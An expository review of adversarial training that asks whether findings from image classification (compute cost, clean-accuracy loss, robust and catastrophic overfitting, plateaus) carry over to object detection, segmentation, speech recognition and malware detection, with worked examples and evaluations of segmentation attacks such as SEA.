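# Whether image-classification findings on adversarial training hold for detection, segmentation, speech and malware

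## Adversarial training and five findings from image classification

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An attacker can often take a picture that an image classifier labels correctly, change each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and get a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training feeds such examples to the model with their correct labels, and makes new ones throughout training so that they exploit the model's current weaknesses.

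Most of what researchers know about adversarial training comes from image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture. Five findings recur: it takes a lot of computation, it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, it overfits in two ways, and the robustness it provides levels off. It is much less clear whether these findings hold for models that draw boxes around objects, label every pixel of a scene, transcribe speech or flag malicious software.

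### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the model's average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker move first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

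Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of such pairs. The model is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The change $\delta$ has the same shape as the input, $\Delta$ is the perturbation set (every change the attacker may make), $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data. For each input, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is also what an attacker tries to do. Training then chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. If the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model there, but a change outside $\Delta$ still might.

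For images, $\Delta$ is nearly always a ball around the original picture, defined by a norm (a measure of the size of $\delta$) and a radius $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most $\epsilon$. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. Bounding it limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many.

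Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the original argument for the $\ell_\infty$ limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for a camera or file format to record. The common radius of 8/255 is well above that threshold, so the argument doesn't quite cover current practice. The objective itself does not require a norm. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, point out that other work has used rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and that the right $\Delta$ depends on the domain.

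### One gradient step, or several

Computing the exact inner maximum for a deep network is an NP-hard problem, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note, so everyone approximates it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

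The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, not its magnitude, and moves every pixel by the full radius $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, this step is optimal if the loss is a linear function of the input. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a tiny slope should move as far as it can. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for an image with thousands of pixels even when $\epsilon$ is small.

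Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ returns $\delta$ to the nearest point of the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, it clips each entry to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.

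Two pixels are enough to see the difference. Take an image with brightness levels (100, 200), a radius of 8 levels, and suppose that the loss changes by $2\delta_1 + \delta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1\delta_2$ when the attacker shifts the pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The slopes are $2-\delta_2/2$ for the first pixel and $1-\delta_1/2$ for the second. At the unaltered image both are positive, so FGSM adds 8 to each pixel and produces (108, 208). The loss changes by $16+8-32=-8$. It has gone down, and the "attack" has made the picture slightly easier to classify. PGD with steps of 3 levels does this:

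| Step | Signs of the slopes | After the step | After projection | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 4.5 |
| 2 | +, − | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 12 |
| 3 | +, − | (9, −3) | (8, −3) | 25 |
| 4 | +, − | (11, −6) | (8, −6) | 34 |
| 5 | +, − | (11, −9) | (8, −8) | 40 |

It ends at (108, 192), which happens to be the true maximum for this loss. The slope for the second pixel changed sign on the way, which a single step could not detect. Implementations also clip the image itself to legal brightness values, as *SORA* (2026) describes for FGSM. If the second pixel had started at 250, a step of +8 would have moved it to 258, and the clip would have returned it to 255.

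PGD adversarial training runs this loop inside the ordinary training loop. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives a version in which the program sets $\delta$ to zero or a random value, runs $N$ attack steps with the weights frozen, and then updates the weights once, using the loss on $x+\delta$. It then attacks the next examples against the new weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used the single-step version in 2014, weighting the loss on clean and FGSM examples equally. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Multi-step attacks soon broke networks trained this way, and PGD became the standard.

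To test whether PGD gets close to the real maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The searches ended at points far apart but with very similar loss values and no outliers, and the group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out rare, isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack, is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack may lower it.

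### The five findings

Adversarial training takes more compute than standard training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. The added compute grows in proportion to the number of steps. Of the several variants that reduce it, the best known is "free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass both to alter the input and to update the weights. Adversarial training also calls for a larger network, since Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying clean images.

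An adversarially trained classifier also tends to have lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images, than the same architecture after ordinary training on the same data. Tsipras and colleagues found that this can depend on the amount of data. Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, but lowered it as the training set grew. Practitioners can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) explains that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, splits the loss into a natural part and a robust part, with an adjustable parameter that sets the balance between them.

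Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the name "robust overfitting" to a pattern in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images reaches a low point and then slowly rises. The best version of the model therefore comes from partway through training, whereas in ordinary deep learning longer training usually does no harm and often helps. The rise in test error is milder when the radius is small, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

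Catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues, is a sudden failure of single-step training. Within one epoch (one pass over the training data), the model loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or jumps. As the two-pixel example illustrates, FGSM works only where the loss is close to a straight line across the allowed set, and training can curve the loss so much that the single step no longer finds anything harmful. Researchers are still proposing remedies, including *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026).

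Catastrophic and robust overfitting are easy to confuse, but Rice and colleagues offer a practical way to tell them apart. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a stronger attack on the *training* images. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out data, because the model still resists the attack on training images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step size enough to avoid the collapse, the slow decline still appeared.

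The last finding is the plateau, a level beyond which a larger model, more data or more compute adds little robust accuracy. Some plateaus have been measured, while others are only forecast. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted curves that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. The curves level off short of perfect accuracy, but this plateau is extrapolated well beyond any model the group trained. They attribute the remaining gap partly to attacked images that people no longer recognise as the original class, so the limit comes from the perturbation set as much as from the networks.

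### What changes in the other four tasks

An object detector returns a class, a rectangular box and a confidence score for each object it finds. Most detectors have a backbone that extracts features and further modules that turn those features into boxes. The backbone usually comes from a network already trained on image classification. The loss has two parts, one for the classes and one for the box coordinates, so an attacker has to decide which to raise. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attack the class loss alone, the box loss alone, and a weighted sum of both, so each detector gets three robust scores. All three attacks stay inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball over the pixels.

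The score is AP50, average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If a 10-by-10 predicted box is 3 pixels to the side of a true box of the same size, the IoU is 70/130, about 0.54, which counts as a hit. At 4 pixels, the IoU is 60/140, about 0.43, which doesn't. The evaluator then ranks all predictions of a class by confidence and, at each step down the list, records precision (the share of predictions so far that are hits) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is roughly the area under the resulting curve, and the reported figure is its mean over classes. For example, if there are two true objects and the three ranked predictions are a hit, a miss and a hit, precision is 1 at half recall and 2/3 at full recall,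 giving an average precision of 0.83. An attacker can lower AP50 by hiding objects, mislabelling them or shifting predicted boxes until their IoU falls below 0.5, and also by making the detector report nonexistent objects with high confidence.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, sky or pedestrian, to every pixel. The attacker is limited to the same $\ell_\infty$ ball as in classification, but Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) stress in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that a single change $\delta$ must flip as many pixel decisions as possible at once, often more than 100,000. An attack on segmentation can therefore partly succeed, whereas a classifier is either right or wrong about an image.

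Two metrics are standard. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct class. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) computes, for each class $s$ over the whole test set,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

and averages over classes. $TP_s$ counts pixels correctly labelled $s$, $FP_s$ counts pixels that wrongly received the label $s$, and $FN_s$ counts pixels of class $s$ that received some other label. Suppose that a test set has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the model calls everything road. Pixel accuracy is 90%. The IoU is 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so mIoU is 45%. An attack that erases every pedestrian may therefore hardly register in the first number. Whether the evaluator counts background pixels matters too. Many benchmarks leave them out, but Croce and colleagues train with a background class, on the reasonable ground that no real attacker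 would be able to confine a perturbation to the foreground.

Speech recognition turns a waveform into text, and the attacker adds a faint sound to the recording. The metric is word error rate (WER),

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100\cdot\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. If the speaker says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the system writes "turn kitchen lights on please", there is one error of each kind in five words, and WER is 60%. Insertions can push it above 100%.

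An untargeted attacker wants a high WER against what the speaker actually said, while a targeted attacker wants a *low* WER against a sentence the attacker chose. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) uses targeted attacks. It studies training with ordinary noise, but the same scoring applies to adversarial training. The attack also keeps reducing the added sound for as long as it still works, so the results include how loud that sound had to be, in decibels relative to the speech. A more robust recogniser may force the attacker to be louder, even if every attack eventually succeeds. A table of accuracies at 8/255 has no direct equivalent of this measure. Pizzi and colleagues also warn that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to audio, partly because an attacker can hide noise where people won't hear it.

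Malware detection differs from the other tasks in what an attacker can change. Mądry and colleagues listed it in 2017 among the security-critical uses of trained classifiers, but their own experiments were on images. A detector labels a file malicious or benign, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The altered file must still run and do its damage, so an attacker can append data that the program never uses, or add code that never executes, but can't shift every byte by a small amount. Many detectors take as input a list of numerical features computed from the file, and a small change to that list need not correspond to any working program. Attackers also try only to make malicious files look benign, since nobody gains much by making their own harmless program look malicious.

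Three rates describe a malware detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious files the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files it flags. Both change with the threshold, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The evasion rate is the share of malicious files that get through after the attacker has altered them, commonly counted only among files the system flagged before the change. Suppose a system flags 950 of 1,000 malicious files and 10 of 10,000 benign ones. Its detection rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. If the attacker alters the 950 flagged files and 380 of them now pass, the evasion rate is 40% and the detection rate under attack is 57%. "Lower clean accuracy" can therefore mean more missed malware, more false alarms, or both.

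### Absent, or never tested

A finding from image classification may be unreported for another task because researchers tested for it and didn't find it, or because nobody ran an experiment that could have revealed it. Papers seldom make clear which, because most researchers are trying to develop a better defence and have no reason to look specifically for robust overfitting.

Each finding requires different evidence at minimum. Testing for extra computation requires training times on comparable hardware, or counts of passes, for both adversarial and normal training. Testing for lower clean accuracy requires a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained normally. Testing for robust overfitting requires measuring robust accuracy on held-out data at several points in a long run, so a paper that reports only its best checkpoint, or only its last, can't show whether it occurred. Catastrophic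 overfitting can be detected only when training uses a single-step attack and evaluation uses a multi-step one. Testing for a plateau requires results from several model or dataset sizes.

Even a proper negative result holds only for the conditions of the experiment. Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with TRADES on two networks and two training schedules. Robust overfitting appeared in every combination except the smaller network on the shorter schedule. Had they run only that combination, they would have had a negative result for a method that overfits in the other three.

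## Three explanations of what should carry over

Whether the five findings carry over to another task depends on what causes them in image classification. The objective explanation is that they follow from the min-max objective, so they should appear wherever someone trains with it. The perturbation explanation is that they depend on the kind of change the attacker can make, so they should carry over only to tasks with a similar perturbation set. The practice explanation is that some apparent differences between tasks arise only because researchers trained certain models too briefly or attacked them too weakly. The literature does not divide the question this way. Most authors defend only part of one explanation, usually for a single finding, and several supply evidence for two.

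### The objective explanation

In 2020, Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting "a general property of the adversarial training formulation" because they saw it on four image datasets, under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, and with FGSM and TRADES as well as PGD. That is good evidence that it isn't specific to CIFAR-10. But every model was an image classifier and both limits were norm balls over pixels, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the formulation alone is enough to cause it.

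For clean accuracy, part of the argument can be made on paper. Write $R_0(\theta)$ for the average loss on unaltered inputs and $R_\Delta(\theta)$ for the average worst-case loss. The attacker may always choose $\delta = 0$, so $R_\Delta(\theta) \ge R_0(\theta)$ for any weights. If $\theta_0$ minimises $R_0$ and $\theta_\Delta$ minimises $R_\Delta$, then

$$R_0(\theta_0) \;\le\; R_0(\theta_\Delta) \;\le\; R_\Delta(\theta_\Delta).$$

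The left-hand inequality means that ideal adversarial training can't reach a lower clean loss than ideal ordinary training, though it can match it if the same weights minimise both the clean and the adversarial loss. This limit applies only to loss averaged over the whole data distribution. With a small training set, adversarial training may generalise better, which would fit the gains in clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues found when data were scarce.

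Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *FrameShield*, calling the trade-off between clean and robust performance "intrinsic to robust optimization in general". Their task is video anomaly detection, finding the frames of a surveillance video that show something unusual, such as a fight or an accident. The training labels indicate only whether a video contains an anomaly, not where. The score is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random anomalous frame above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Each cell below gives AUROC on clean videos, then under a 1,000-step PGD attack with radius 0.5/255.

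| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6 / 8.0 | 97.1 / 81.3 | not reported |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4 / 5.4 | 89.5 / 87.1 | 93.2 / 78.9 |
| TAD | 93.4 / 7.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 90.1 / 61.5 |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8 / 9.3 | 80.2 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 67.1 |
| MSAD | 86.3 / 8.6 | 78.9 / 76.2 | 80.5 / 64.8 |

Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 7.4 to 8.3 points on four datasets and by 1.5 points on UCSD Ped2. The TRADES loss recovered 1.6 to 5.0 of those points but lowered scores under attack by 8.2 to 15.7 points. The robustness looks real, since two other attack suites lowered the attacked scores by at most 7.2 points on the three datasets where the group ran them.

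One would expect this if the trade-off were intrinsic, although testing three training recipes can't rule out another that avoids it. The result extends the clean-accuracy finding beyond image classification, but it doesn't show whether the objective or the perturbation set is responsible, because the attacker again works inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball over pixels. Nearly all evidence from detection and segmentation has the same problem. Telling the two explanations apart requires a task with the same objective and a very different perturbation set $\Delta$, and malware detection is the obvious candidate.

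The objective explanation of plateaus has some support from theory. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews earlier results in which robust learning needs far more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple data models. It also cites bounds on robust generalisation that unavoidably depend on input dimension unless the data have additional structure. These results are not specific to images. If they apply in practice, a fixed dataset limits robust accuracy however large the model gets, and more data should raise that limit. The theory therefore supports a plateau as models grow much better than a plateau as datasets grow.

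### The perturbation explanation

The usual $\ell_\infty$ ball allows only small, continuous changes to an image, the loss has a gradient with respect to each change, and the altered image nearly always keeps its correct label. PGD adversarial training relies on all three properties. If the findings also depend on these properties, they may fail in a task that lacks them.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain where the properties fail. They distinguish the feature space, the numerical vectors a classifier reads, from the problem space, real objects such as images or working programs. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For images and audio, an attacker can differentiate this mapping and use the gradients to find which pixels or sound samples to change. For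 software, the mapping is typically neither differentiable nor invertible, so an attacker may know exactly which change $\delta^*$ to the features would fool the detector but still have no program with the changed features.

To add one harmless-looking feature to a malicious Android app, Pierazzi and colleagues transplant code from a benign app. The transplanted code needs valid parameters and imported classes, which add further features that the group calls side-effect features and writes as $\eta$. The detector therefore receives $x + \delta^* + \eta$ instead of the intended $x + \delta^*$. Because $\eta$ does not follow the gradient, it can help or spoil the attack. The altered app must also look plausible to an analyst and survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code.

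Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object exists only if an attack on the feature vector exists. The converse requires the further assumption that the attacker can produce every allowed feature change in a real object. This holds for images, where the attacker can set each pixel independently, but generally fails for software. For software, a norm ball can also exclude programs whose features have changed a lot but which still work as malware. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore write that limits on the norm are "often insufficient to determine the risk and feasibility of an attack". They support this by evading an Android detector that had looked robust when other researchers measured attacks by the number of features altered.

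Pierazzi and colleagues exempt images and audio from this criticism. If the perturbation explanation is right, speech recognition should behave much like image classification, and malware detection is the likely exception. They don't make this prediction themselves, since they write about how to construct and compare attacks, not about overfitting or plateaus. Malware attacks also differ from one another. In their comparison of published attacks, one that appends bytes to the end of a Windows file has no side-effect features, though its feature mapping still isn't differentiable.

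Tasks that do use norm balls also provide evidence for this explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports milder robust overfitting at small radii, with the same objective throughout. Nafez and colleagues saw a sharper dependence on radius in video. On ShanghaiTech, with a correct label for every frame, their detector trained stably at 0.5/255, but at 1/255 and 2/255 its performance on *clean* videos fell almost to chance.

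They attribute this to the size of the input. A video of 100 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 15 million values, against 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of an FGSM step grows with the number of input values, so an attacker with the same radius can change the output far more on video. Deep networks aren't linear, but comparing two tasks at 8/255 may still mean comparing attackers of quite different strengths.

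*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradient concentration, where a few pixels account for most of the gradient even though FGSM moves every pixel equally far. The proposed method still takes one step but adapts the norm that shapes it to how concentrated the gradient is. It prevented catastrophic overfitting in every configuration tested. This suggests that the geometry of the perturbation matters, though the method also changes training practice by choosing the attack in a new way.

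### The practice explanation

The best case for the practice explanation comes from semantic segmentation. In 2023, Croce and colleagues ran stronger attacks on earlier adversarially trained segmentation models and found some of them completely non-robust. They then trained their own on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. Two-step adversarial training for 50 epochs, from a backbone with ordinary pre-training, gave almost no robustness, although the same number of steps and epochs is enough for a classifier on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Two-step training did work for segmentation when they ran it for 300 epochs or started from an adversarially trained backbone, so much of the apparent difference between the tasks came from training time and starting weights.

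Croce and colleagues also argue that segmentation is harder to attack because the attack has to flip so many pixels at once. The usual cross-entropy loss gives the largest gradients to pixels that the model already gets wrong, so much of each attack step is wasted on them. This difficulty is part of the task, so a longer training run or a better backbone may compensate for it but can't remove it.

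Poorly adapted adversarial training can give the false impression that the method barely works on video. Nafez and colleagues applied their adversarial training protocol to four earlier anomaly detectors. On ShanghaiTech, these reached an AUROC of only 15.4% to 18.3% under attack, compared with 87.1% for their own method, and each lost 4.4 to 8.5 points on clean videos.

Nafez and colleagues blame frozen feature extractors in two of the models. The other two score a video by its most suspicious frame, so the gradient passes through that frame alone and the training attack barely changes the others. At test time, the attacker alters every frame. This diagnosis is plausible, but they were promoting a rival method, and they changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each fault contributed. It does show that a model can lose clean accuracy and gain very little robustness.

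### Predictions for the five findings

| Finding | Objective | Perturbation | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Recurs in every task, because the inner maximisation always needs a search. | Recurs where gradients guide the search. In malware, the cost depends on how hard it is to find working programs. | Varies within each task, because attack steps, epochs and starting weights set the bill. |
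| Lower clean accuracy | Recurs when data are plentiful, because the weights that are best in the worst case are rarely the best on ordinary inputs. | Grows with the radius. Could be absent in malware if real attackers can alter only features that a good detector doesn't need. | Seems absent where attacks are weak, because a model that never became robust has given up little. |
| Robust overfitting | Recurs in any long enough run, because fitting worst cases takes more data than fitting ordinary inputs. | Recurs at large radii and fades at small ones, because a small set adds little to what the model must fit. | Goes unseen where runs are short or papers report only the best checkpoint. |
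| Catastrophic overfitting | No firm prediction, because the objective does not specify how to search for the worst case. | Recurs where one gradient step must cover a continuous set. Has no direct counterpart in a discrete search without gradients. | Appears only where someone trains with a single step, because several steps can follow a curved loss. |
| Plateau | Recurs as models grow, because a fixed dataset limits robust learning. | Depends on whether allowed changes can blur the right answer. A working malicious program stays malicious, so malware should lack that limit. | Appears early and then rises, because longer training or better starting weights add robustness. |

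A single good counterexample would weaken the objective explanation. It would have to be a model that withstands several strong attacks and still matches the clean accuracy of an otherwise identical model with ordinary training, or one whose robustness, checked regularly, does not decline over a long training run. As the radius shrinks to zero, the objective becomes that of ordinary training and all five findings must disappear, so a negative result at a tiny radius is weak evidence against the explanation.

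The perturbation explanation would be less plausible if the same five findings held for malware detectors trained on changes that attackers can make to real programs. It would also be less plausible if one of the findings did not hold for a segmentation model or object detector, despite careful training and a comparable pixel attack.

A difference that remains when researchers match the attacks, training length and starting weights would be evidence against the practice explanation. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports a small test of this type on adversarial prompt tuning, in which training adjusts the prompts of a vision-language model. A gap in robust loss between classes used in training and new classes appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and over runs of 50 to 200 epochs, though its size varied, so a single bad setting isn't the cause. Rice and colleagues did a similar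 check on image classifiers for a different phenomenon, robust overfitting during training, and found that smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove it.

### Where two explanations are both true

The objective and perturbation explanations are compatible if the objective produces a finding and the perturbation set determines its size. The radius experiments fit this reading well. A larger radius made robust overfitting worse on CIFAR-10, and on video it turned a moderate loss of clean performance into a collapse. If this reading is right, we can't say whether a finding carries over to a task without specifying the attacker.

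The objective and practice explanations can both be true, and segmentation is the clearest case. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, noticed that models published as robust performed about as well on clean images as ordinary ones. This surprised them because image classifiers show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and they guessed that the models weren't robust. When they ran ten attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result, models trained on half clean and half adversarial examples had almost no robustness left. The expected trade-off had led them to a fault in how earlier researchers tested their models.

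If every missing trade-off counts as a sign of weak testing, no result can count against the objective explanation. Halmosi and colleagues come close to this problem in their assessment of the models of Croce and colleagues. Those models kept nearly all their clean performance and still had substantial robust pixel accuracy after all ten attacks. Halmosi and colleagues judged them vulnerable on a different metric, mIoU averaged over individual images, which gives more weight to small objects. There is good reason to use that metric, because small objects count for little in pixel accuracy. But a fair test of the trade-off would fix the metric, the radius and the set of attacks before anyone sees the scores.

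## Whether reported robustness survives stronger attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound loose. If researchers attack segmentation models weakly and classifiers strongly, the segmentation models will seem more robust even if adversarial training works equally well in both tasks. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early attacks on segmentation models made slow progress, which created the mistaken belief that these models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

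Comparisons between tasks have to use models that have held up against strong attacks. Most such tests so far have been on segmentation models, with fewer on detection and speech models. Malware detectors need a different kind of test, because an altered file still has to run.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide for attacking segmentation

A segmentation network computes a score for each of $K$ classes at every pixel and converts the scores into probabilities. If a pixel's correct class gets probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss at that pixel is $-\log p$. An ordinary PGD attack follows the gradient of this loss summed over all pixels, so pixels with large gradients have the most influence on each step.

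Croce and colleagues prove limits on the length of one pixel's gradient, taken with respect to its $K$ scores $u$:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\mathrm{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

Both limits rise as $p$ falls. On PASCAL VOC, $K$ is 21, for twenty kinds of object and the background. Compare a pixel with $p = 0.01$, which the network must already be getting wrong, with a pixel at $p = 0.9$, which it gets right. The squared length lies between 1.03 and 1.97 for the wrong pixel, and between 0.0105 and 0.11 for the right one. Taking square roots, the wrong pixel's gradient is somewhere between 3 and 14 times as long. (The lower figure is too cautious. If all the remaining probability at $p = 0.9$ went to a single rival class, the gradient would be only 0.14 long, so the real ratio is at least 7.)

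This does no harm in image classification, where the attack is finished once the image is misclassified, but in segmentation it wastes effort on pixels that are already misclassified. The bounds explain why attacks with other losses work better in practice, but they can't prove that cross-entropy attacks are weak because they don't cover how strongly each score responds to changes in the image.

### Masked losses, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the SEA ensemble

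The simplest remedy is Croce and colleagues' masked cross-entropy, which includes a pixel's loss only while the network still labels that pixel correctly. Because the loss ignores misclassified pixels, a later step may return them to the right label, and the search can go back and forth.

A balanced version of this loss also divides each pixel's contribution by the number of training pixels in its class. If the training data contained 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel. This version is meant to lower mIoU, which the attacker can't optimise one image at a time because the metric pools pixels from the whole test set. But a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, because false positives can only lower IoU. The average of these shares across classes is therefore an upper limit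 on mIoU, and the attacker can reduce that limit one image at a time.

The third loss keeps every pixel but gives less weight to those that are badly wrong. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer and, unlike cross-entropy, it has a maximum. From the derivation by Croce and colleagues, its gradient at a pixel is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied in length by $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$, a factor that shrinks to zero as $p$ does. For the same two pixels:

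| | Already wrong, $p=0.01$ | Still right, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cross-entropy gradient | 1.01 to 1.40 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Jensen-Shannon factor | 0.023 | 0.336 |
| Length of Jensen-Shannon gradient | 0.023 to 0.032 | 0.034 to 0.112 |

The pixel that is still right now has the longer gradient, even at the least favourable ends of the two ranges.

Masking tends to work better at large radii and Jensen-Shannon divergence at small ones. Croce and colleagues conjecture that at a large radius the attacker pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return to the correct class. They also tried the new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. This makes sense, since a model in training needs to learn from the pixels it gets most wrong.

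Their other improvement is to shrink the radius during the attack. Searches sometimes got stuck, but a larger radius drove accuracy to zero, which meant that the gradients still held useful information. The attack therefore starts at twice the permitted radius, drops to one and a half times, and then to the permitted radius, projecting the previous result onto the smaller ball at each drop. For a limit of 8/255 and 300 iterations, it runs 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. This schedule beat both 300 iterations at a constant radius and three random restarts of 100 iterations each in nearly every case.

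The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs this procedure once with each of the three losses and keeps the worst result. For pixel accuracy, that is the most damaging of the three attacks on each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others, so SEA starts with the attack that works best overall and swaps attacks image by image until the pooled score stops falling.

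### How DDC-AT collapsed

Xu, Zhao and Jia published DDC-AT in 2021 to make segmentation networks robust. It adds extra branches to the network during training and uses batches that are half clean and half adversarial. In 2023, Croce and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT model with SEA and two earlier segmentation attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD, running each individual attack for 300 iterations. They ran the same attacks on their own model, a UPerNet segmentation network adversarially trained at 4/255 from a robust backbone. They measured pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC.

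| Model and radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| DDC-AT, 8/255 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Croce and colleagues' model, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Croce and colleagues' model, 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| Croce and colleagues' model, 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

DDC-AT has practically no robustness, even at a quarter of the usual radius. Both older attacks had already brought its accuracy below 8%, so SEA wasn't really needed to show this. SEA makes far more difference for a model with some robustness, at a radius where that robustness is running out. At 12/255, CosPGD left Croce and colleagues' model with twice the accuracy that SEA did.

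The number of iterations also matters. SEA became substantially stronger when run for 300 iterations instead of 50, but running it for 500 lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1 points. Many published figures come from much shorter attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects results for an adversarially trained PSPNet, another common segmentation network. Ten-step attacks at 8/255 lowered its mIoU from 74.78 to between 17 and 21. Ten steps are too few to confirm the partial robustness that these results suggest.

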